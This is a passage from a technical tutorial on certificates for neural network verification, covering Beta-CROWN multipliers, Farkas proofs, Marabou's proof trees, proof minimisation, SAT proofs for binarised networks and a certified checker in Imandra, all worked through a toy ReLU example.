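For networks with many inputs, solvers usually split on the sign of a hidden unit's input instead. If h_1 is unstable, one case contains the network inputs with h_1 ≥ 0 and the other contains those with h_1 ≤ 0. Every number satisfies at least one of these conditions, so a certificate that proves both cases needs no separate proof that they cover every input.

The ReLU is linear in each case, with a_1 = h_1 in the first and a_1 = 0 in the second. These are the two cases of the exact calculation for m_1 in the section on solvers. Both formulas for m_1 have a minimum of 0.6 even over the whole box, so two cases are enough, whereas the four quadrants only gave 0.35.

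The margin m_2 is harder. In the original network, m_2 = 0.5·a_2 + a_1 + 0.3, which equals 1.5·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + 0.3 in the case h_1 ≥ 0. The minimum of this formula over the box is −0.2, at (0, 1). But h_1 = −1 there, so this input is outside the case. CROWN's last step still uses it because that step minimises over the whole box, not just the triangle where h_1 ≥ 0.

A linear programming solver can take the condition h_1 ≥ 0 into account, but such solvers are slow and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the condition in the backward pass. Let B be the box, g a formula that is a lower bound on the margin in the case h ≥ 0, and β any number that is at least 0. Then

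min { g(x) : x in B, h(x) ≥ 0 } ≥ min { g(x) − β·h(x) : x in B }.

The proof takes two steps:

1. Take any x in B with h(x) ≥ 0. Since β·h(x) is at least 0, g(x) ≥ g(x) − β·h(x).
2. This x is one of the inputs in B, so g(x) − β·h(x) is at least the minimum of that expression over all of B.

The right-hand side no longer contains the condition, so the solver can minimise over the box as usual. Subtracting β·h raises the objective at excluded inputs, where h is negative, and lowers it where h is positive. For the case h ≤ 0, the solver adds β·h instead.

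In the example, subtracting β·h_1 gives

(1.5 − β)·x_1 + (β − 0.5)·x_2 + 0.3.

With β = 0 the bound is −0.2. It rises by the same amount as β until β reaches 0.5, stays at 0.3 until β = 1.5, and then falls. For example, β = 0.8 gives 0.7·x_1 + 0.3·x_2 + 0.3, whose minimum is 0.3, which is the true minimum. In the other case, h_1 ≤ 0, the margin is 0.5·x_1 + 0.5·x_2 + 0.3, and β = 0 gives a bound of 0.3. Together, the two cases prove m_2 ≥ 0.3.

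In a deeper network, h depends on the inputs through earlier ReLUs, so the solver can't subtract it at the end. It does so when the backward pass reaches the layer that contains h:

1. Replace the ReLUs of the layer. For a unit that the solver has split, use h or 0 exactly. For an unstable unit that it hasn't split, use the usual lines.
2. For each split unit, subtract its β from the coefficient of h in the case h ≥ 0, or add it in the case h ≤ 0.
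3. Continue to the previous layer with the new coefficients. Their signs determine which lines to use there.

Every split unit has its own β, and the solver uses gradient search to find good values for β and the slopes α together. We don't have to trust this search, because Wang and colleagues prove that any permitted values give a valid bound. The only condition on β is that it isn't negative, since a negative β can produce a false bound. For example, if g is 0.5 − h_1, then β = −1 gives g + h_1 = 0.5 everywhere. This is a false lower bound, because g is −0.5 at (1, 0), where h_1 = 1.

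The multipliers also handle cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a solver has cut the box to x_1 ≤ 0.4 and x_2 ≥ 0.5 and then considers the case h_1 ≥ 0. On this smaller box, h_1 is at most −0.1, so subtracting β·h_1 adds at least 0.1·β to the objective. A large enough β makes the bound positive whatever the margin is. The bound is valid because the case contains no input that could violate it.

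Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to 1,000 times over branch and bound with linear programming on a common set of image classification queries. A solver's performance depends partly on which ReLU it chooses to split. One rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Another takes more computation, trying the best few candidates and comparing the resulting bounds. A certificate doesn't need to include how the solver chose its splits, because a poor choice only leads to more leaves.

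### What a checker needs for ReLU splits

A certificate with ReLU splits can use the same kind of tree as one with input cuts, except that each split is on a hidden unit at 0 instead of on an input. For each leaf, the producer includes the slopes and multipliers. The checker confirms that every split has both cases, every slope is between 0 and 1, and no multiplier is negative. Then it does the backward pass and minimises the result over the box. It takes the sign of each condition from the path to the leaf, so the producer can't assume h_1 ≥ 0 in the case where h_1 ≤ 0.

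A limit on a hidden unit that holds for the whole box also holds in every leaf, but solvers often compute tighter limits inside a case, and these hold only in that case and its subcases. If a checker accepted "h_1 lies between 0 and 1" from the first case and used it in the second, it would treat the ReLU as active where its input is negative. The certificate therefore has to attach each limit to a place in the tree, and the checker has to confirm it there. Slopes don't have this restriction, because any slope between 0 and 1 is valid in every leaf. The producer can store one set of slopes for many leaves if the bounds are still good enough.

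A multiplier such as 0.8 lets the solver use a condition that holds in only part of the box. The phases −1, 0 and 1 in the `beta` field of TorchLean's node certificates can't replace these multipliers, because TorchLean accepts a phase only if the unit's interval already implies it.

On the quadrant with x_1 ≥ 0.5 and x_2 ≤ 0.5, h_1 lies between 0 and 1, and the checker accepts phase 1. For the case h_1 ≥ 0 on the full box, the interval for h_1 is still −1 to 1, so the checker rejects phase 1. It is right to do so, because the certificate covers every input in the box and has no place for the assumption h_1 ≥ 0. TorchLean's node certificates can therefore justify the leaves of an input split, but not those of a ReLU split. Input splits can't exactly replace a ReLU split either, since h_1 remains unstable in every box on the diagonal. Supporting ReLU splits would require a list of assumptions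 for each leaf, the multipliers, and a check that the opposite cases are proved too.

### Proofs from other branch-and-bound solvers

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the certificate that their method implies. For branch and bound, the certificate is a finite set of regions that cover the input box, with a bound on the margin for each region. For verifiers that search like SAT solvers, it is a refutation, a proof that no combination of ReLU states is compatible with a counterexample. A verifier in either group may still have no way of writing its certificate to a file.

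Marabou does write such files, as trees with a linear programming proof at each leaf. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proposes a similar tree in which each node stores a region and the ReLU states assumed so far. Each leaf needs either a valid counterexample or a certificate that none exists, and the paper proves that splitting is a sound proof rule. The proposed method also lets a solver merge the bounds of several cases into one statement about their parent. In the quadrant example, the merged statement would be that m_1 is at least 0.35 on the whole box, and later steps could use it without going back to the four leaves. The verifier ny can export certificates from its β-CROWN command, but the example in its documentation doesn't involve a split.

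NeuralSAT searches like a SAT solver. According to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), it represents the state of each ReLU as a Boolean variable and chooses states one at a time. A second component, which combines linear programming with bound propagation, tests whether the states chosen so far still allow a counterexample. If they don't, NeuralSAT learns a clause that rules out the conflicting combination. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, discusses proof generation as future work.

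A certificate for such a search could have two parts. The first would contain the learned clauses, each with a numerical proof, such as slopes and multipliers for a β-CROWN bound. For the margin m_1 in the running example, two clauses are enough, one to rule out counterexamples with h_1 active and one to rule out those with h_1 inactive. The second part would prove that no assignment of states satisfies all the clauses. This is an ordinary SAT problem, so existing SAT proof checkers could handle it. The proof would also show that the clauses cover every case. If the producer left out the clause for the active case, "h_1 is active" would satisfy the remaining clause, and no proof of unsatisfiability would exist.

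Clauses could also make certificates shorter. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that Marabou's proofs grow with the number of splits. A clause that mentions only two ReLUs holds for every state of the others. If ten other ReLUs are unstable, one numerical proof covers all 1,024 combinations of their states, while a tree that splits on those ten first would need a separate proof for each.

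## How do certificates from linear programming work?

Linear programming finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints. If the constraints contradict each other, some list of multipliers proves it, and checking the list takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison with 0. To prove that a margin is positive, the producer assumes that a counterexample exists and writes this assumption and the network as linear constraints. It then supplies multipliers, called a Farkas certificate, that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

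### A contradiction from four inequalities

In the running example, h_1 = x_1 − x_2, a_2 = x_1 + x_2 and m_1 = a_2 − a_1 + 0.6. Suppose some input in the box gives z_0 − z_1 ≤ 0, so that m_1 ≤ 0. That input satisfies four inequalities.

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| a_2 − a_1 + 0.6 ≤ 0 | the assumption | 1 |
| a_1 − 0.5·h_1 − 0.5 ≤ 0 | the upper line of the ReLU | 1 |
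| −x_1 ≤ 0 | the input box | 0.5 |
| −x_2 ≤ 0 | the input box | 1.5 |

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives

a_2 − 0.5·h_1 − 0.5·x_1 − 1.5·x_2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.

Replacing a_2 and h_1 with their definitions cancels every variable and leaves 0.1 ≤ 0. This is false, so no such input exists. The multipliers of inequalities can't be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

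The number 0.1 is also CROWN's bound on m_1. The two always agree in this way, because each step of CROWN's backward pass adds a multiple of a known constraint:

- Replacing h by a weighted sum adds a multiple of the equation that defines h. This multiple can have either sign.
- Replacing a ReLU that has the coefficient −c adds c times its upper-line inequality.
- Replacing a ReLU that has the coefficient c by α·h adds c·α times the inequality h − a ≤ 0 and c·(1 − α) times −a ≤ 0. Both multipliers are at least 0 exactly when α lies between 0 and 1, the range that CROWN allows.
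- Subtracting β·h in β-CROWN adds β times the inequality −h ≤ 0, which holds in the case h ≥ 0.
- Minimising over the box adds, for each input, a multiple of one of its two limits.

Multipliers that obey these sign rules are called a feasible solution of the "dual" problem. Every feasible solution proves a valid bound, and the best one proves the strongest bound that the constraints allow. A linear programming solver searches for the best multipliers, while CROWN uses the ones its backward pass produces. The best bound from linear programming is therefore at least as strong as CROWN's when both use the same lines and limits.

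It is no better on m_1. The values x_1 = x_2 = 0 and a_1 = 0.5 satisfy all the linear constraints and give a margin of 0.1, although the real ReLU outputs 0 there, so no multipliers can prove a lower bound above 0.1. If the constant is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same values give a margin of −0.1 and look like a counterexample. No Farkas certificate then exists until the solver splits the query or tightens the limits.

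### The Farkas lemma for bounded variables

Marabou, the verifier that reduces queries to linear constraints, uses a version of the Farkas lemma in which every variable has a lower and an upper limit. Let V be the list of variables v_1, …, v_n, let A·V = 0 be a set of linear equations, and let l_i ≤ v_i ≤ u_i be the limits. Isac and colleagues prove that exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some V satisfies all the equations and limits.
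- There is a vector w, with one number for each equation, that combines the equations into c_1·v_1 + … + c_n·v_n = 0, where the left side is negative for every V within the limits.

To test a given w, the checker computes the coefficients c_i and then the largest value that the left side can take. It uses the upper limit where the coefficient is positive and the lower limit where it is negative:

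(sum of c_i·u_i over all c_i > 0) + (sum of c_i·l_i over all c_i < 0) < 0.

If the test succeeds, the constraints have no solution. A solution would satisfy every equation, so the combined left side would equal 0, but that side is negative for all values within the limits. The checker relies only on this argument. The converse also holds, so whenever the constraints have no solution, there is a suitable w for the producer to find.

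The running example fits this format after a small change. The equations have no constants, so let d = a_2 − a_1 and s = 0.5·h_1 − a_1. The assumption m_1 ≤ 0 becomes the limit d ≤ −0.6, and the upper line becomes the limit s ≥ −0.5. The equations are:

1. x_1 − x_2 − h_1 = 0
2. x_1 + x_2 − a_2 = 0
3. a_2 − a_1 − d = 0
4. 0.5·h_1 − a_1 − s = 0

The certificate is w = (0.5, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives

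d − s − 0.5·x_1 − 1.5·x_2 = 0.

The left side is at most −0.6 + 0.5 − 0 − 0 = −0.1, so it can't be 0. Some entries of w are negative, which is allowed because an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number. The certificate can omit the multipliers 0.5 and 1.5 for the input limits, because they appear as coefficients when the checker combines the equations.

This format also tolerates rounding errors in w. If the producer writes 0.49 instead of 0.5, the term 0.01·h_1 remains. Since h_1 is at most 1, the largest value of the left side rises from −0.1 to −0.09, and the proof still holds. In the version with four inequalities, the variables have to cancel exactly, so the same change would invalidate the certificate. A floating-point solver can thus export its multipliers unchanged if the total stays clearly below 0.

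### Marabou's proof tree

Marabou's proofs split on a ReLU's state instead of using its upper line. The certificate is a tree with the original query at its root. Each split creates one child for the inactive case, with h ≤ 0 and a = 0, and one for the active case, with h ≥ 0 and a = h. Every leaf needs a proof that its constraints have no solution.

In the variant with the constant 0.4, a counterexample requires d ≤ −0.4, and a single split on h_1 is enough. Equations 1 to 3 stay the same, and the active case adds h_1 − a_1 = 0 as equation 4.

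| Case | w | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 inactive, so a_1 = 0 | (0, 0, −1) | d + a_1 − a_2 = 0 | −0.4 + 0 − 0 = −0.4 |
| h_1 active, so a_1 = h_1 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | d − 2·x_2 = 0 | −0.4 − 0 = −0.4 |

Some leaves don't need a vector because the limits on a single variable already contradict each other. For example, a split may set a ReLU's output to 0 while the query requires it to be at least 0.25. The leaf then contains only the variable's name.

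Marabou gets most of its vectors from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. The algorithm stops with "no solution" when one of the resulting equations forces a variable outside its limits. The certificate must list the multiplier of each original equation in the sum that produces this last equation. Isac and colleagues recover these multipliers by giving each original equation its own extra variable, fixed at 0. After any number of steps, the coefficient of an extra variable in the current equation gives the multiplier of the original equation it was added to.

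The solver also tightens the limits of individual variables as it runs. It may do this thousands of times, and many of these steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction, so storing a proof of each would waste memory. Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower limit and one to justify its current upper limit. Both refer only to "ground" limits, which come from the query or from a split.

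The toy query from the first section shows how the vectors change. In that query, x_1 lies between 2 and 3, and x_2 lies between −1 and 1. The first hidden unit receives p = x_1 − x_2 and outputs P, and the second receives q = −2·P. When both units are active, the proof needs three equations: x_1 − x_2 − p = 0, −2·P − q = 0 and p − P = 0.

| New limit | Reason | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 1 | p = x_1 − x_2 is at least 2 − 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
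| P ≥ 1 | P = p | (1, 0, 1) |
| q ≤ −2 | q = −2·P | (−2, 1, −2) |

To get each new vector, Marabou multiplies the vectors of the limits it used by their coefficients and adds the vector for the new equation. The last vector is −2·(1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 0) = (−2, 1, −2), which combines the three equations into −2·x_1 + 2·x_2 − q = 0. In this case q is at least 0, so the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. It therefore cannot equal 0, and the leaf is closed. The proof no longer contains the intermediate limits on p and P.

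A child in the tree inherits its parent's vectors, which remain valid because a split can only narrow the ground limits. For example, a vector that proves an upper limit of 3 in the parent may prove a tighter upper limit of 1 in the child.

### Lemmas for limits that come from a ReLU

Linear combinations can't derive every useful limit. If a ReLU's input is at most −2, its output is 0, but the linear facts a ≥ 0 and a ≥ h never bound a from above. Marabou therefore stores such a limit as a lemma. A lemma consists of the new limit, a Farkas vector for the limit that it follows from, and the name of a rule. Isac and colleagues support five rules for a ReLU with input h and output a:

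- If a ≥ L for a positive L, then h ≥ L.
- If h ≥ L for a positive L, then a ≥ L.
- If a ≤ U, then h ≤ U.
- If h ≤ U and U is not positive, then a ≤ 0.
- If h ≤ U for a positive U, then a ≤ U.

Later vectors can use the new limit as a ground limit. With lemmas, the toy query needs no split, because the second and fourth rules justify the two ReLU steps of the argument in the first section.

The checker has to know the permitted rules in advance. If the certificate could bring its own rules, a faulty producer could include a false one. Given the user's query and the tree, the checker works as follows:

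1. Confirm that the constraints at the root match the query.
2. Visit the tree from the root downwards, keeping a list of the equations and limits that hold at the current node.
3. At each split, confirm that the children are the two cases of a ReLU that occurs in the query.
4. For each lemma, confirm its Farkas vector and the use of its rule, then add the new limit to the list.
5. At each leaf, combine the equations and confirm that the largest value is negative.

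None of this requires division, which Isac and colleagues count as an advantage because it makes the arithmetic more stable. They propose to trust the checker's code as it stands. (A later project rewrote the checker in the proof assistant Imandra in order to prove it correct.)

In the 2022 version of Marabou, the proof check didn't cover preprocessing, which simplifies each query before the search, because Marabou started producing proofs only after this step. The proof tree starts from the simplified query, so checking it can't reveal a mistake in the simplification. The developers also switched off the methods for tightening limits that couldn't yet produce proofs.

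### When a leaf fails

Marabou computes in floating point, so rounding errors may make the vector for a leaf so inaccurate that the largest value is positive, even though a better vector would prove the leaf. Isac and colleagues send each failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver (a program that combines logical search with arithmetic, in this case exact). SMT solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but a leaf is a much smaller problem because the splits above it have already fixed many ReLUs.

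In a test on 113 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the checker rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves. The failures came from 16 queries, with a large share from one query. cvc5 proved all 77 leaves, so Marabou's answers were right and only the certificates were bad. Relying on cvc5 this way adds a large program to the trusted computing base. To avoid this, cvc5 would have to write its own proof for each rejected leaf, and that proof could replace the faulty vector in the tree.

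### Removing lemmas that a proof doesn't need

Marabou stores lemmas as it finds them, including some that the proof turns out not to need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, from November 2025, describes how to remove these. Whenever the solver closes a leaf, the method checks which limits the sign test uses on the combined equation. If a lemma supplied one of those limits, the leaf depends on that lemma. The method then examines the lemma's own vector in the same way, and so on back to the query. The lemmas are numbered in the order the solver found them, and each can depend only on earlier ones, which rules out circular proofs.

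The paper's example has two lemmas, a_2 ≤ 0 and h_3 ≤ 0, and a leaf with the combined equation

−a_1 + h_3 − 2·a_2 − 4·a_3 + 2·y = 0.

The query requires y ≤ −1, and ReLU outputs are never negative, so the left side is at most −2. The coefficient of a_2 is negative, so the test uses the lower limit of a_2, and the lemma a_2 ≤ 0 is irrelevant. The lemma h_3 ≤ 0 does affect the total, but without it the original limit h_3 ≤ 1 still keeps the left side at or below −1, so the proof works without either lemma.

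A leaf can lose several lemmas as long as the total stays below 0. The method calculates each lemma's contribution and removes the smallest first, which removes as many dependencies as possible from that one vector. This isn't always best for the whole tree. Suppose a vector can lose at most 1, and its two lemmas contribute 0.5 and 0.6, so only one can be removed. If another leaf depends on the first lemma anyway, removing the second is better, despite its larger contribution. The method therefore keeps lemmas that the proof already uses elsewhere. A variant first tries to remove lemmas that depend on many others.

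As printed, the algorithm also removes a lemma when the contributions add up to exactly the distance to 0. At a leaf, this would leave a total of 0, which is not a contradiction, so the comparison there should be strict. The checker would reject such a leaf, so the mistake can't make it accept an invalid proof. The minimiser cut the average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark.

### Certificates with exact fractions

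*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, a proposal from December 2025, uses inequalities instead of bounded variables and writes all numbers as fractions. Let A·v ≤ b be a list of inequalities and λ a list of multipliers, none of them negative. The proposal has two main kinds of certificate:

- A Farkas certificate satisfies λ·A = 0 and λ·b < 0, so the inequalities have no solution.
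- A dual bound certificate satisfies λ·A = g and λ·b ≤ β, so g·v ≤ β for every v that satisfies the inequalities.

CROWN bounds have the second form. For m_1, the claim is −m_1 ≤ −0.1, and the multipliers are the same as in the opening example, without the one for the assumption. A dual bound certificate is more useful than a refutation when the solver will reuse the bound, for instance to show that a ReLU is stable.

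The proposal's worked example has an output y = z_1 − z_2, where z_1 is at most 1 and z_2 is never negative. Adding z_1 ≤ 1, −z_2 ≤ 0, y − z_1 + z_2 ≤ 0 and the assumption −y ≤ −11/10, each with multiplier 1, gives 0 ≤ −1/10, which is false. This certificate rules out outputs of 1.1 or more, but it doesn't prove the intended property, y ≤ 1. Proving that would require ruling out y > 1, and a linear program can't express a strict inequality. Robustness doesn't have this problem, because the opposite of a positive margin m is m ≤ 0, which isn't strict.

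A Farkas certificate checked in exact arithmetic can still support a false claim if the inequalities it combines are false. For example, the false upper line 0.4·h_1 + 0.4 from the section on replay would give such a certificate for the false claim that 0.9 − a_1 is always positive. The proposal's theorems assume that every exact behaviour of the network satisfies the inequalities, but the multiplier test doesn't confirm this. A checker therefore has to construct the inequalities from the network itself and confirm the limits behind each ReLU line with separate certificates. The proposal includes certificates for these limits, but it comes only as pseudocode.

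### SAT proofs for binarised networks

Some networks need no real-valued arithmetic. In a binarised network, each unit outputs 0 or 1 and each weight is 1 or −1. A unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus its bias is at least 0, which is equivalent to requiring that at least k of n true/false conditions on its inputs hold. The input region contains all inputs that differ from a given one in at most a stated number of bits.

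SAT solvers can handle such networks, but translating a unit into ordinary clauses adds variables and clauses in proportion to its number of inputs. Networks with a few hundred units can produce millions of clauses. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the counting conditions as they are and adds a proof step that derives a clause directly from a unit.

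For example, let x_4 be true exactly when at least two of the conditions "x_1", "not x_2" and "x_3" hold, and suppose the solver already knows that x_4 is false. It can write down the clause "not x_1 or not x_3". To check this clause, the checker assumes the opposite, that x_1 and x_3 are both true. Two conditions then hold, so x_4 must be true, which is a contradiction, and the checker accepts the clause. The solver can derive "x_2 or not x_3" in the same way. If the query contains the clause "x_1 or not x_2", then x_3 must be false, because a true x_3 would force x_1 to be false and x_2 to be true, which violates that clause. The proof then continues with ordinary SAT steps until it reaches the empty clause.

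The solver records these steps only for the clauses that its analysis of a dead end uses. A separate program then adds details that speed up the check. This program doesn't test the new steps and doesn't have to be trusted, because the final checker tests them. While building the system, Yang and colleagues ran benchmarks through it and found a bug in their solver, which sometimes drew wrong conclusions from a unit after reversing its conditions. They write that the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. The finished system certified 124 of 125 robustness queries that have no counterexample.

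The same method can certify an approximate count of the counterexamples in the region, and the count holds with a stated probability. This is useful when a network isn't fully robust and so can't be proved robust.

### How the formats compare

The table compares these three formats with replayed CROWN certificates.

| Format | Activations | What the checker has to know | Arithmetic | What the file stores |
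|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed CROWN | any with proven upper and lower lines | a rule for each type of operation | floating point with a tolerance in TorchLean | slopes, plus multipliers for ReLU splits |
| Marabou's proof trees | piecewise linear, such as ReLU and max pooling | the Farkas test, the splits and the lemma rules | floating-point multipliers, with room for small errors | one vector per leaf and per lemma |
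| Rational certificates | piecewise linear | the multiplier test, the splits and the ReLU lines | exact fractions | multipliers for each leaf and each derived limit |
| SAT proofs | units that output 0 or 1 | the counting rule and the clause rules | whole numbers | clauses |

The Farkas test is the most general rule in the table. It works the same way whether an equation comes from a fully connected layer, a convolution, an average-pooling layer or a skip connection, whereas a replay checker needs code for each. But the program that translates the network into equations is still part of the trusted computing base. If it ignored the stride of an average-pooling window, as auto_LiRPA did, every Farkas vector could be valid for the wrong network.

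The two kinds of certificate for ReLU networks are similar in size per leaf. For the digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, a certificate for the margin has up to 3,072 slopes. A Farkas vector in Marabou's current encoding has about 6,100 numbers, because each ReLU has one equation for its input and one for the difference between its output and input. Combining the equations takes roughly one multiplication per weight, about as much work as one backward pass. The number of leaves and lemmas matters more. Without the upper line, Marabou needs a split or lemmas in cases such as m_1, where CROWN proves the original query in one pass. For example, under the assumption m_1 ≤ 0, the lemmas h_1 ≥ 0.6 and a_1 ≤ 1 lead to a contradiction without a split, but each lemma adds another vector.

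Marabou's format could include CROWN's bounds, since they are Farkas certificates too. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* leaves this to future work because it requires proofs of the linear relaxations. For a ReLU, one more lemma rule would be enough: if l ≤ h ≤ u with l < 0 < u, then (u − l)·a ≤ u·(h − l). The rule needs no division, and its proof is the short argument about the two sides of the bend. For h_1 in the running example, it gives 2·a_1 ≤ h_1 + 1. Curved functions such as the sigmoid are harder, because the checker would have to confirm that a line stays on one side of a curve whose values it can't compute exactly as fractions.

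## What guarantees that the checker itself is right?

A short checker can still contain a serious mistake. Suppose a checker for Marabou's proof trees handles the active case of a ReLU split by setting the upper limit of the ReLU's input h to 0, instead of the lower limit. Both cases then cover only inputs with h ≤ 0. Take the margin 0.6 − a_1 from the running example, where a_1 = ReLU(h_1) and h_1 = x_1 − x_2. Whenever h_1 ≤ 0, a_1 is 0 and the margin is 0.6, so the checker accepts a proof that the margin is always positive, even though it is −0.4 at (1, 0).

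### Reading, proving once, proving every time

The simplest safeguard is to keep the checker short and have people read it. Marabou's original checker, in C++, relies on this. But a reader may miss an error like the one above, because the wrong line looks almost the same as the right one.

A soundness theorem gives a stronger guarantee. Developers write the checker in a language that a proof assistant supports, state a theorem that the property holds whenever the checker accepts a certificate, and use the proof assistant to check a proof of that theorem. This is done once, and the checker then runs as an ordinary compiled program, so its users still rely on the compiler and on the program's arithmetic behaving as the theorem assumes.

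The strongest guarantee comes from a new proof for every query. The checker turns each certificate into a proof that the margin is positive on the given box, and the proof assistant's kernel (the small program that checks proofs) confirms it. Lean users already do this on small problems with `linarith`, a command for linear inequalities. An untrusted search finds multipliers, such as 1, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 for m_1 in the running example, and the command uses them to build a proof for the kernel to check. A bug in the search can only make the command fail. For a network with millions of weights, the proof has to account for millions of multiplications, so people look for shortcuts. One is `native_decide`, which runs the compiled checker and accepts its answer as an axiom, so the user has to trust the compiler again.

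| What could be wrong | Short program | Program with a soundness theorem | Kernel proof for every query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checking rules | people read them | proved once | proved |
| The code that reads the network and the property | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| The compiler and libraries | trusted | trusted | trusted only where the kernel uses them |
| The arithmetic | trusted | trusted to match the theorem | part of the proof |
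| The proof assistant | not used | trusted for one proof | trusted for every proof |

The table leaves out the code that reads the certificate because that code doesn't have to be right. A soundness theorem covers every certificate, so if the code misreads a multiplier, the checker tests a different certificate, and an acceptance is still justified. The code that reads the network does have to be right, because if it swaps two weights, the checker proves a bound for the wrong network.

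Kernels can have bugs too, but Lean can export its proofs, so anyone who doubts its kernel can recheck them with a kernel someone else wrote.

### From C++ to Imandra

The C++ checker that Isac and colleagues added to Marabou in 2022 computes in floating point and has no correctness proof. A group that included Isac then rewrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language (a subset of OCaml) and a theorem prover. Proofs in Imandra apply directly to the code that runs, rather than to a separate mathematical model that could differ from it. Imandra also computes with fractions of any length. Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, so the new checker can use Marabou's vectors as they are and combine them without rounding.

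Proving the checker sound took several years. In 2023, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* presented a working checker and a precise statement of what its leaf test should guarantee. At that point, the group had proved only supporting facts, for example that multiplying one of two vectors by c multiplies their dot product by c. In 2024, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues described the next version, which they call Imarabou, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. It had a proof for the leaf test and for some facts about splits, but not for the checker as a whole. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues proved that the check of an entire tree is sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

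### What the Imandra theorem says

A query in this setting has four parts: a matrix A of linear equations, lists u and l of upper and lower limits, and a list C of ReLU constraints. Let T be a proof tree. The theorem is:

if check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) = true, then no vector v satisfies A·v = 0, l ≤ v ≤ u and every constraint in C.

The proof starts at the leaves, where the checker relies on the Farkas lemma. Desmartin and colleagues state the lemma with polynomials because Imandra can automate proofs in that form more easily than proofs about matrices. Each limit becomes an expression that must be at least 0, and each equation becomes an expression that must equal 0. For the running example, with d = a_2 − a_1 and s = 0.5·h_1 − a_1 as before, the certificate amounts to

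(−0.6 − d) + (s + 0.5) + 0.5·x_1 + 1.5·x_2 + (d − s − 0.5·x_1 − 1.5·x_2) = −0.1.

At a solution, the first four terms would be at least 0 and the last bracket would equal 0, so the sum couldn't be −0.1. The Imandra proof covers only this direction of the lemma, which is enough for soundness. It takes nearly 200 lines, including auxiliary lemmas.

The next step shows that the two cases of a split cover every solution of the parent's query. Marabou gives each ReLU a helper variable, equal to the output minus the input, which is 0 exactly when the ReLU passes its input on. If v solves the parent's query, then either the ReLU's input is negative and its output is 0, which satisfies the limits of the inactive case, or its input is at least 0 and the helper variable is 0, which satisfies those of the active case. The proof also allows a split on a single variable, which is at most k in one case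 and at least k in the other.

Induction over the tree then shows that if the checker accepts a tree, the query at its root has no solution. Any solution would also solve the query of one of the root's two children, then of one of that child's children, and so on down to a leaf. But the leaf test has shown that the leaf's query has no solution.

The lemma about ReLU splits, as printed in the paper, contains the mistake described at the start of this section. It sets the upper limit of the ReLU's input to 0 in the active case too, which makes the lemma false, because a solution with a positive input fits neither case. The paper's program and the written proof after the lemma both correctly set the lower limit to 0 in that case. Imandra checked the program, so the misprint doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows how easily several careful people can overlook such an error.

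The theorem assumes that the matrix and the lists have matching dimensions, and that every ReLU split refers to a constraint in C. The program tests both conditions before it accepts. The network can contain only ReLUs and linear layers, although the method would extend to other piecewise linear functions.

### What the Imandra theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover the lemma rules that Marabou uses to tighten limits across a ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these rules in Imandra but haven't proved that their code applies them correctly, so they switched the rules off in Marabou for their experiments. The rules are elementary, and proving the code correct should be much easier than what the group has already done. For now, the theorem covers only proofs that Marabou writes without these lemmas, which it needs on larger problems.

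The theorem also covers only the query. Marabou's proof file contains the query's equations, limits and ReLU constraints along with the tree, and someone has to confirm that they describe the intended network and property. The limits include those for hidden units, which the verifier computes by propagating the input box through the network, and a bug in this step can make the query wrong. Suppose the verifier is checking the margin 0.6 − a_1 and a bug makes it write h_1 ≤ 0.5 and a_1 ≤ 0.5, although both values can reach 1. A counterexample needs a_1 ≥ 0.6, so the query has no solution. The checker accepts the proof and the theorem holds, but the network still violates the property at (1, 0). A safe checker would compute the initial limits itself, and IBP is enough for this. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the theorem to networks and to properties written in the specification language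 Vehicle.

They tested the checker on proofs about robot controllers and a network that predicts vehicle collisions. It accepted all 456 proofs under five megabytes, as did the C++ checker, so they found no case where floating-point arithmetic had caused an error in the C++ checker. The user also has to trust Imandra's prover. Repeating the checker's correctness proof in another system would remove that dependence, and the group names Isabelle, ACL2, Lean, PVS and Rocq as candidates.

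### Arithmetic inside the checker

Theorems about checkers usually speak of real numbers, while most programs round. A network with one input shows how this can produce a false acceptance. Let h = x lie between −1 and 0.5, let a = ReLU(h), and let the margin be 0.5 − a. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0, a tie, so a checker must not accept the claim that the margin is always positive. The upper line for this ReLU is h/3 + 1/3. CROWN's lower bound takes its minimum at h = 0.5, where it equals

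(1/2 − 1/3) − (1/3)·(1/2) = 0.

In 64-bit floating point, the number closest to 1/3 is slightly smaller than 1/3. The computed line is therefore slightly too low, and the bound on the margin is slightly too high.

| Arithmetic | Computed bound | Is the bound above 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | 0 | no, so the checker rejects |
| Floating point, rounded to nearest | about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | yes, so the checker accepts a false claim |
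| Floating point, rounded outwards | about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | no, so the checker rejects |

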